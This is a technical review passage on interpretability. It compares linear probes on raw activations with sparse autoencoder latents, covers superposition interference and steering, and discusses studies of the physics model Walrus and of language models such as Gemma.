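Even a correlation that passes this test doesn't identify what the coordinate represents, as *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* points out for neurons. Energy is particularly difficult because, in the earlier version of the spring study, the masses and spring constants differed between trajectories. Multiplying all of them by the same factor leaves the motion unchanged but multiplies the energy by that factor, so the positions alone don't determine the energy. The researchers also rescaled each series of positions before writing it into the prompt. A coordinate can therefore correlate with the energy only through some property of the numbers that tends to vary with it, such as how fast the masses oscillate.

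### From correlation to influence

In the current version of their paper, Song and colleagues used gradients to test whether the model uses the energy-correlated coordinates. They multiplied each coordinate's value by the gradient of the log-probability of the digits the model wrote. If the value is 2 and the gradient is 0.05, the attribution is 0.1, which means that a 1% increase in the coordinate would raise the log-probability by about 0.001. They ranked the coordinates by their correlation with energy, divided them into groups and compared each group's mean correlation with its median attribution. Groups that correlated more strongly with energy also had larger attributions. They found no such pattern for position, which suggests that the energy signal isn't simply copied from the input.

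This is weaker evidence than an intervention. Attribution depends on a coordinate's whole value, including any constant part, while correlation depends only on how it varies. A coordinate that stays between 9.9 and 10.1 can have a large attribution almost entirely because of the constant 10, even if its variation has no effect. Subtracting the average before multiplying by the gradient would fix that. The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes, and it measures their effect on the probability of certain digits rather than on the size of the number.

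In the earlier version, Song and colleagues did intervene, removing the SAE latents most correlated with energy and measuring how much the forecast error rose. For the springs, it rose at all three history lengths tested, from 256 to 1,024 steps. For a second system, three pendulums coupled by springs, it rose mainly with long histories, and latents correlated with kinetic energy only when the history was long. However, the researchers compared the altered forecast with the original one. If they decoded the remaining latents and put the result into the model, the rise includes the error from replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, as it probably does in Mishra's study of Chronos.

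An analyst can run the same kind of test on raw activations without this problem. The analyst fits a direction for energy on some trajectories, then shifts the activations of other trajectories along that direction and compares the change in the forecast with the change from equally large shifts in random directions.

### What limits a linear readout

A probe can read a feature even when the coordinates are polysemantic. Suppose one feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another has the direction (0.8, −0.6). Each coordinate responds to both features, so both coordinates are polysemantic. If the features have strengths of 2 and 3, the activation is (3.6, −0.2). Its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 2, the strength of the first feature. The readout is exact because the two directions are orthogonal.

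Errors appear when the directions overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the readout as a sum over features. Let b be the probe's direction, and let the features have directions a₁, a₂, … and strengths s₁, s₂, …. Then

b·x = s₁(b·a₁) + s₂(b·a₂) + …

If the probe is meant to read the first feature, every other term is interference.

The typical size of the interference is easy to calculate for random directions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1. If no direction is preferred, its squared dot product with any fixed unit vector is 1/d on average, and the dot product itself averages zero. With k other features, each as strong as the target, the squares add up to k/d. So the interference, as a share of the signal, is typically

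√(k/d)

In 4,096 dimensions, 50 other features give noise of √(50/4096), or about 0.11 of the signal. Five give about 0.035, and 500 give 0.35.

These are typical values for one readout, and some readouts will do worse. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) bounds the error of all readouts at once. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions with no other noise, the bound guarantees with 99% probability that no readout is off by more than 0.64 when 50 features are active, or 0.20 when 5 are active. The number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features.

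The requirement is much stricter if the readouts have to work for every possible combination of features, because in the worst case all the interference has the same sign. With 50 features and a typical overlap of 1/√4096, or 1/64, the interference would add up to 50/64, or 0.78 of the signal. Garg and colleagues prove that this guarantee requires the number of dimensions to grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. An analyst who studies ordinary inputs can usually rely on the typical case, as long as the active features aren't a rare combination whose interference mostly has the same sign.

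### Why a narrow task may be easier

A table of spring positions contains no people, places or opinions, so it probably activates fewer features than ordinary text does. By the formula above, a tenth as many active features would reduce the interference by a factor of about three. This supports the suggestion that raw activations may be clear enough, though tracking three masses over hundreds of steps could also require many features.

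Only features that vary within the task add noise. If the feature "this is a list of numbers" has the same strength in every example, its interference is constant, and the probe's offset removes it.

A trained probe can also cancel interference. Suppose two features with strengths s₁ and s₂ have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6. The activation's dot product with the first feature's direction is s₁ + 0.6s₂. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly s₁, because (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8). Fitting a probe finds such a direction if the second feature varies in the data. The new direction has length 1.25, so it amplifies other noise by 25%.

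An exact probe needs much less extra length when there are many dimensions. If 200 features with random directions vary within a task, then in 4,096 dimensions each has an exact probe that is typically only about 2.5% longer than the feature's own direction. The model may store 100,000 features in superposition, but this hardly affects a probe for this task if the probe has enough training data.

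A direction that works well as a probe can still be wrong for steering. Adding the probe direction (1, −0.75) to the activation raises the first feature by 1.56 and lowers the second by 0.94. To change only the first feature, the analyst has to add (1, 0).

### Where the estimate breaks down

The calculation assumes random directions, but related features, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas" and "December", often have similar directions. If 50 other features are all present and each has a dot product of 0.05 with the target, their total interference is 2.5 times the signal, compared with the 0.11 expected for random directions. A narrow task may increase the interference, since the features that remain active are likely to be related.

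Features that always occur together cause a different difficulty. If fast oscillation and high energy coincide in every example, a probe can't learn to distinguish them, however much data it gets. In a simulated system, the analyst can create examples where one occurs without the other.

A single dominant direction also breaks the estimate. If one feature is 100 times as strong as the target, its interference alone is typically 100/64, or about 1.6 times the signal. The offset removes this interference if the feature is constant. If the feature varies, the analyst can subtract it, much as Delisle and Tan did with the first principal component. They found massive activations well after the first token in Qwen-2.5-7B, so Qwen3 is worth checking for them too.

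### Measuring the interference

An analyst can measure interference, and conserved quantities make this unusually easy. Total energy stays constant within a trajectory while the positions swing back and forth, so a clean readout of energy should stay constant too. Suppose the readout differs by 1.0 between low-energy and high-energy trajectories and has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each one. The interference is then 0.3 of the signal, as much as about 460 equally strong random features would cause in 5,120 dimensions. For quantities that aren't conserved, the analyst can run simulations that hold the quantity fixed and vary everything else.

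The analyst can also use the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², to estimate how many directions vary, where the λ are the variances along the principal components. If 10 directions vary equally, the ratio is 10. If one direction has 90% of the variance and a thousand others share the rest, it is only about 1.2, so the analyst should remove a dominant direction first. A much lower ratio on the springs than on ordinary text would be evidence that the task is narrow, but it wouldn't show that each direction stands for one physical quantity.

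*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that models that predict video mostly represent motion as a speed and a direction instead of as horizontal and vertical velocities. The subspace for direction of motion is nearly orthogonal to the one that separates possible from impossible events. This is encouraging for probing raw activations, but small random subspaces in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal too, so the overlap has to be compared with that baseline.

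An analyst who claims that a direction represents energy in general should also check what else activates it in ordinary text. This check isn't necessary for a claim about the spring task alone.

### Methods for raw activations and their controls

**Single coordinates.** Correlating each coordinate with a quantity needs no training, but it can badly underestimate what the activations contain. Suppose energy accounts for 1% of the variance, along a random direction in 5,120 dimensions, and the rest is spread evenly. The best single coordinate would correlate with energy at about 0.36, while a readout along the right direction would reach 0.99. A high correlation in many coordinates may only mean that energy accounts for much of the variance at that token. To test whether individual coordinates are special, the analyst can apply one random rotation to all the activations and repeat the search.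 If the best correlation hardly falls, the original result isn't evidence that they are.

A linear probe combines all the coordinates, so it can also fit noise. With 5,120 weights, it can usually match any labels for 640 examples exactly. It therefore has to be tested on new data, which for the springs means whole trajectories left out of training. If the analyst splits the time steps at random, steps from the same trajectory can end up in both the training and test data, and the probe can do well by memorising each trajectory's energy.

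*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026), another study of video models, applies this rule to scenes. It divides 57 scenes into five groups and tests each group with probes trained on the other four. It computes confidence intervals by resampling the scenes without retraining the probes, so the intervals leave out the variation that retraining would add.

A probe also needs a baseline that shows how much the model contributes. The last few positions in the prompt approximately determine the velocities, and a simple formula can convert those to roughly the kinetic energy. If a small regression on the input numbers predicts energy as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model computed it. An untrained copy of the network is another useful baseline.

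The **difference of means** is the average activation over examples with a property minus the average over examples without it. It has no weights to fit, which helps when examples are few. But it includes everything else that differs between the two groups, and unlike a probe, it doesn't cancel interference. It also includes noise. If the groups consist of 18 and 10 independent examples and don't really differ, the difference of their means is still about 39% as long as a typical example's deviation from the average. Randomly reassigning the examples to the two groups shows how large a difference to expect from noise alone.

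**Principal components.** Finding principal components requires no labels, but the directions that vary most may not be the ones that affect the output. In time series, even a high-dimensional random walk has principal components that trace smooth cosine curves over time, and the first accounts for about 61% of the variance. An analyst who expects oscillations could easily mistake these curves for a representation of the springs. The analyst can check whether the same components appear in other trajectories, whether they follow the actual phase of the motion, and whether changing them changes the forecast.

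### Two studies of Walrus

Two research groups have looked for physical concepts in Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that predicts the next state of fluids and other physical systems. One group used raw activations, and the other used an SAE.

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations of Walrus's last transformer block over simulated flows with vortices, then subtracted the average over smooth, parallel flows. Adding this difference of means to the activations during a forecast produced vortices in a smooth flow, and subtracting it removed vortices from a flow that had them.

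Producing vortices where none would have formed shows that the intervention does more than suppress change. Subtraction alone could not have shown this. Walrus predicts how the state changes from one step to the next, so subtraction might have suppressed all change and kept the flow in its smooth initial state.

In the same way, Fear and colleagues found a direction that made fluids mix more diffusely and one that made the simulation run faster. The speed direction comes from an especially clean contrast between physically identical simulations sampled at different frame rates. The vortex contrast is less clean because the flows also differ in Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less. Based on the parameters listed in the paper, the average is about 237,000 for the smooth flows and 125,000 for the flows with vortices. The vortex direction may therefore also include Walrus's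 representation of viscosity.

Some directions carried over to other systems. The vortex direction increased the amount of rotation in a simulation of colliding gases, and in a chemical reaction it turned moving spots into spirals. Averaging the direction over all positions in the grid usually helped. Without averaging, adding the direction and subtracting it both increased convection in a fluid heated from below. The unaveraged version probably also encodes where the vortices were in the original simulations.

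Fear and colleagues judge most of these effects by eye, from plots of the flow, and they don't test random directions of the same length. When a flow was far from forming vortices, forcing one to appear made the pressure and velocity unphysical. The experiments also leave open whether Walrus simulates a vortex growing by plausible physics or only produces something that looks like one. This is hard to settle because the direction is added after the last transformer block, so within each time step it can only affect the decoder, which turns the activations into the predicted change.

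In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a TopK SAE with 22,528 latents, 32 active at a time, on block 20, in the middle of Walrus. They ranked the latents by how closely their total activation followed enstrophy, the squared vorticity (local spin) summed over the whole flow. In a reference simulation, the best latent had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy.

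Rosenfeld and Sonnewald set a significance threshold of 0.30 by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. About 10% of all latents passed it according to the main text, or 6% according to a figure caption. They conclude that enstrophy isn't specific enough to pick out the latents that matter.

The threshold is probably also too low. *Attention rhythmically samples multi-feature objects in working memory* discusses the criticism that tests that shuffle time points ignore how similar neighbouring values are, so too many chance results count as significant. The correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it often exceeds 0.30. For the rate of change of enstrophy, which should drift less, the best latent reached only 0.50, against a threshold of 0.48. Pairing the latents with the enstrophy curve of a different simulation would be a better test.

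The spatial patterns were also unstable. Some latents marked the same bands of fluid in two simulations at time step 15, but not at later steps. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald say the instability could come from the SAE, from looking at a single layer or from their ranking, rather than from Walrus itself.

| | Steering study | SAE study |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last of 40 blocks | Block 20 |
| Directions | Differences between averages of raw activations | 22,528 SAE latents |
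| Question | Does adding a direction change the forecast as expected? | Does a latent follow enstrophy over time and across simulations? |
| Forecasts | Many steps, each based on the one before | One step at a time, from simulated data |
| Main result | Vortices, diffusion and speed changed as intended in many cases | Strong correlations, but no stable match with physical quantities |

The studies tested different things at different layers, so their results don't show that raw activations are better than SAE features. Steering a forecast with a direction doesn't require any single latent to follow enstrophy, and a latent that does follow it may not affect the forecast. The steering study also started from a labelled contrast, whereas the SAE learned its directions without one.

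A fair comparison would use block 20 for both the raw activations and the SAE latents. The analyst would train a linear probe for enstrophy on the raw activations from some simulations and test it on others, with the same time steps and baseline as for the latents. If the probe tracked enstrophy consistently while individual latents tracked it only intermittently, the SAE would be dividing one quantity among many latents. If the probe were just as intermittent, it would be more likely that Walrus doesn't represent enstrophy linearly at that layer.

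## Raw activations and SAE latents compared on language-model tasks

Several groups have compared raw activations and SAE latents from language models more directly than the two Walrus studies allow, scoring both the same way on the same tasks. Raw activations have mostly done better, but nearly all of these tasks start from a concept that someone has already named.

### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of probes, published as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. They recorded the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, at the last token of each prompt, and encoded it with Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

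For each dataset, the SAE classifier was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. Five kinds of classifier were trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

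With this many classifiers, some SAE probe will have the best test score on some datasets by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected classifiers by their validation scores. For each dataset, they chose the best classifier from the raw-activation classifiers alone, then from a pool that also included the SAE probes, and compared the two choices on the test data. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe from the larger pool for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than with the raw-activation classifiers alone.

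This design can put SAEs at a disadvantage, because each extra candidate increases the chance of picking one that does well only on the validation data. But the best SAE probe also did worse on average than the best baseline when the two were compared directly.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to lose when data are plentiful, since the latents leave out part of the activation. They hoped that a short list of meaningful latents would help when a good probe is hard to learn, and tested four such settings:

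- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples are positive.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels are flipped. This also spoils the validation data, so here they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations.
- **Shifted data:** eight datasets in which the test prompts differ from the training prompts, for example in language.

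On average, the SAE probes did not improve performance in any of the four. They also had no significant advantage in Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope SAEs.

A latent failed on one of the shifted datasets, where the task was to detect the phrase "living room" and the test prompts were in French. The latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on the English prompts but only 0.64 on the French ones. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was always less active than in English, and in French it didn't activate at all.

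Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset about the misuse of biology. Its probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probe's win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the raw-activation probes in that comparison still used only the last token. Once they added a raw-activation probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7%.

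### A test on harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one collection with harmless ones from another. A further 3,850 prompts came from different sources and included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusal) that weren't in the training data. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous request.

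A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. The best single latent couldn't fit the training data. On ordinary test data, probes on five or more latents did almost as well as the linear probe, but they did worse on the shifted prompts.

The team had predicted the opposite, because they thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns and so would work better on new kinds of prompts. They also suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat text, but fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

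The result was one reason the team gave less priority to basic research on SAEs, although they still considered SAEs useful tools. Because the linear probe was almost perfect, the SAE probes could at best have tied with it, but they performed clearly worse.

### Lost in the reconstruction or spread over many latents

An SAE probe can do badly because the SAE lost the relevant information or because the information is spread over more latents than the probe uses. A probe on the reconstruction x̂ helps to tell these apart. If the probe's direction is w, its output is

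w·x̂ = w·b + z₁(w·d₁) + … + zₘ(w·dₘ)

The SAE reconstruction x̂ combines all the latents in a weighted sum. So if a linear probe works on x̂ but a probe on 16 latents fails, the information is present but spread across the latents. If a probe works on the raw activation x but not on x̂, the SAE has lost the information or made it harder to read.

Smith and colleagues compared probes on SAE reconstructions with probes on the raw activations. On ordinary test data, the reconstruction probes scored only about 0.002 lower. The reconstructions therefore lost very little of the information the probes use, so single latents fail on this data mostly because that information is spread across many latents. On the shifted prompts, the drop was 0.048 for the original SAEs and 0.039 for the fine-tuned ones. If these figures are differences in AUC, a probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions ranks about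 5% of positive-negative pairs wrongly, compared with 0.1% for a probe on the raw activations.

Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. Alternatively, the information may survive in x̂, but the training prompts may not be enough for the probe to learn a direction that also works on the shifted ones. Training a new probe on reconstructions of some shifted prompts and testing it on others would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe reached 0.999, the information would still be in x̂.

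They didn't train probes on the error e. In the study of verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on e could detect properties such as the truth of a statement, though no better than probes trained on the raw activations. A successful probe on e doesn't prove that the property is missing from the reconstruction x̂, because both may carry it.

A probe already trained on the raw activations gives a more direct answer, because its output splits exactly:

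w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

Suppose the probe's average output is 2.0 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. If the reconstruction x̂ accounts for 1.6 of this difference and the error e for 0.4, the SAE has lost a fifth of the signal that this probe uses. Splitting the output this way requires no further training, and it also works for a probe that predicts a number.

Even a perfect SAE could fail a test that allows only a few latents. A reader made this point in reply to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels. Suppose a label depends on the sum of 100 independent features of equal weight, and the SAE has one exact latent for each. The best 16 latents would correlate with the full sum at only √(16/100) = 0.4, while a linear probe on the raw activations could use all 100 features. If the label depends on something the model doesn't represent linearly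 at the chosen layer, raw-activation classifiers can still combine many weak clues.

Korznikov and colleagues found that a large dictionary will contain some latents that match a concept by chance, so the latents a probe selects also need to be compared with a control. Delisle and Tan include such a control in their probing tests, a probe on 20 active latents chosen at random.

### Steering

Because steering leaves the reconstruction error in place, a bad result must come from the direction, its strength or the choice of latent, not from splicing in the SAE's reconstruction.

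*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests whether a method can make a language model bring a given concept into its answers, as judged by another language model. Steering with SAE latents did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than adding a difference of means. The benchmark's materials suit supervised methods such as difference of means because they provide a labelled contrast. They include instructions for writing an ordinary answer and another that works in the concept while avoiding the words of its definition.

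Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. When they selected and labeled the latents with a supervised procedure, SAE steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. They also found that the SAE may not need to be very sparse to steer this well.

So the earlier SAE scores probably depend a good deal on the choice of latents. Automatic descriptions can easily mislead the person choosing. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

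The improvement depends on a supervised selection procedure, which needs information about the concept in advance. If labelled examples are available, a difference of means is easier to obtain and doesn't require an SAE. The rebuttal shows that SAEs can steer well, but not that they are the best choice, since coming close to LoRA doesn't establish that they match prompting.

### Reconstruction scores and usefulness

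*SAEBench* (2025), the collection that Karvonen used to test fine-tuned SAEs, lets researchers check whether a better reconstruction goes with more useful latents. Its tests include probing with a few latents, the quality of automatic descriptions, and the editing of single facts. Two more tests remove latents:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on data in which all doctors are male. It then measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the latents most associated with gender.
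- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the latents that matter most to the probe for one class, and checks whether the probes for related classes keep working.

Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but Kantamneni and Engels point out that they don't consistently do better on most of the practical tests in SAEBench. They also compared eight designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on Gemma-2-2B. Probing improved slightly with newer designs, but not significantly.

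Reconstruction error may affect probe quality. In Gemma-2-9B, SAEs with more active latents per token (a higher L0) gave better probes, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. A higher L0 usually lowers reconstruction error, but it also affects which latents the SAE learns, so this result doesn't prove that lower error made the probes better.

The weak link between the two kinds of score may partly reflect how noisy the tests are. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. From the variation between runs, Chanin calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores have to be before the difference means anything:

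| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing one fact: intended change | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The 113-dataset version of probing, added later and based on Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, was the most reliable test in the audit. For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

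This noise hides real relationships. If only a tenth of the variance in a test's scores reflects true differences between SAEs, a true correlation of 0.8 with reconstruction quality would be measured as about 0.25. The problem is worst for very similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the tests' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with one another. For four variants of one design, the average was 0.08, so the tests barely agreed on which variant was best.

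SCR and TPP also have a more basic fault. With 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better than trained ones. Chanin then used artificial activations with 16,384 known features, which allowed him to build an SAE that is correct for every feature it covers. With 10 latents, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this one on SCR. With 500, the correlation between SCR and how closely the latents matched the true features was −0.64. Probing scores tracked this match much better, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 on labels that combined several features.

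This weakens some of the evidence on how changes to an SAE affect its latents. Karvonen's finding that fine-tuning made misleading cues harder to remove comes from an SCR-type test, as does part of the evidence on ReSAE. The probing gain from whitening is better supported, because with a single latent it was more than 5 percentage points, which exceeds the larger of the two probing thresholds if the noise was similar.

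### Later attempts to close the gap

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reruns the probing task on eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B. Its method, DL-FISTA, learns a dictionary like an SAE's, but finds the sparse code for each activation by solving an optimisation problem instead of running an encoder once. DL-FISTA did better than a TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and better than a probe on the raw activations on six.

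DL-FISTA averaged 92.38 and the raw-activation probe 92.21, with reported uncertainties of 0.07 and 0.16, so DL-FISTA's advantage is very small and about as large as the noise. The ordinary SAE never beat the raw activations. These results suggest that a weak encoder causes part of the SAE's disadvantage. This fits reasonably well with Engels and colleagues' finding that a slower search for the active latents slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

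Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed the decoder instead. An ordinary decoder only adds up the contributions of individual latents, so it can't distinguish the company name "Starbucks" from a text that mentions both stars and coffee, unless the name has its own latent. PolySAE's decoder also includes terms for products of two or three latents, such as z₁z₂. For GPT-2 small this requires only 3% more parameters.

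Across GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, probes on PolySAE latents had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, about 8% higher on average than probes on ordinary SAE latents. Reconstruction error was about the same, so this is another case where usefulness changed without a similar change in reconstruction. The comparison doesn't show whether probes on PolySAE latents do as well as probes on raw activations.

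### Finding concepts and acting on them

Probing and steering benchmarks both begin with a known concept. Peng and colleagues (2025) respond to the negative results by arguing that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. A linear probe is trained on the labels, so it isn't surprising that it predicts them better than latents learned without labels.

Smith and colleagues discovered a flaw in their data when they looked at which SAE latents best separated harmful from harmless requests. One of the best appeared to respond to question marks, which nobody had thought of training a probe for. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, so the SAE contributed to the raw-activation probe's excellent result.

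Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mainly to full stops classified the texts with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space.

A latent for ungrammatical text seemed to conflict with many of the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models judged 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote contradicted the label for 25%. On sentences with a wrong label, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the raw activations. Logistic regression learns from the wrong labels, while the SAE is trained without labels. On the full set of corrected labels, however, the two were about equally accurate.

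Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have noticed both faults without an SAE. They ran the logistic regression probe from the human-or-machine dataset over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that its output was highest mostly on punctuation. But this method shows only what most influences the probe overall, so it might miss an accidental cue that was second or third in importance, which separate SAE latents could reveal. The SAE was also much quicker to use, because descriptions of its latents were already available online.

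SAEs therefore need to be compared with baselines on discovery as much as on probing. Marks, who led the work on sparse feature circuits, mentions a language-model auditing exercise in which simple semantic search through the training data was a good alternative to SAEs. If a simple method finds the same things, the SAE's success is less impressive, even if the discovery was real.

Marks also objects to using probing to test SAEs. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which might be false even if the SAE were perfect. A member of the Google DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the SAEs didn't find the right concepts or that harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts. Another reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse,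 instead of a label that people chose. That would better test whether the latents match what the model uses.

Some tasks fit neither side of the distinction. Suppose a classifier has to identify people's professions from their biographies, but in the training data all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The analyst knows that gender is a problem but has no examples of female professors or male nurses, so a probe trained on these data can't separate gender from profession. With an SAE, the analyst can read the descriptions of the latents and remove the latents related to gender. Marks considers this kind of use more important than finding unexpected concepts. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so this task was easier than it first seemed.

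Reconstruction error does less harm when SAE latents are used for discovery than when they are used for prediction, because for discovery a latent only has to give researchers a hypothesis to test on the raw activations. But researchers using latents will still miss any concept that lies entirely in the error.

### From yes-or-no labels to numbers

Kantamneni and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because researchers mostly think of latents as either on or off. Their results, like Google DeepMind's, therefore provide little evidence about how precisely a probe can estimate a quantity.

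A probe can have a high AUC and still be imprecise. For example, a temperature readout with a typical error of 1.5 °C distinguishes days at 10 °C from days at 20 °C with an AUC above 0.9999, but its AUC is only 0.59 for days at 20.0 °C and 20.5 °C. Two readouts can therefore do equally well on the easy task and differ greatly in precision, which matters for a forecast. Similarly, a probe on the reconstruction that loses just 0.002 in AUC might lose much more accuracy when predicting a number.

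Selecting latents is also harder when the target is a number. Kantamneni and colleagues' method compares a latent's average activation between two classes, and the obvious replacement for a numeric target is correlation. But an SAE may divide a quantity into ranges. If the values run evenly from 0 to 100 and a latent is active only between 40 and 60, its correlation with the quantity can be zero, even though its activation narrows the value to a fifth of the range. A probe on a few latents selected by correlation would then miss it.

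*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) comes closer to a numerical task. One of its targets is angular error, the angle between a neutrino's estimated and true directions, which is unrelated to the SAE's reconstruction error. A linear probe on the full representation predicted angular error with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the study's validation criteria. The same was true of event shape. The SAE separated clean signals from auxiliary ones, which principal component analysis had combined in a single direction. However, the angular-error probe was again scored by AUC, which measures how well it ranked or sorted the events, not how many degrees its prediction was off.

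Linear probes won't necessarily predict every quantity better from raw activations than from SAE latents. If one coordinate of x is a velocity v, which can be positive or negative, a linear probe can't compute the speed |v| from it. But a ReLU SAE may have one latent for positive velocities and another for negative ones, and their sum is |v|. A fair comparison on numerical quantities would therefore include a small nonlinear network on the raw activations, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for classification. It would also include regressions on x, x̂, all the latents and e, with each one's error on new data reported in the units of the quantity.
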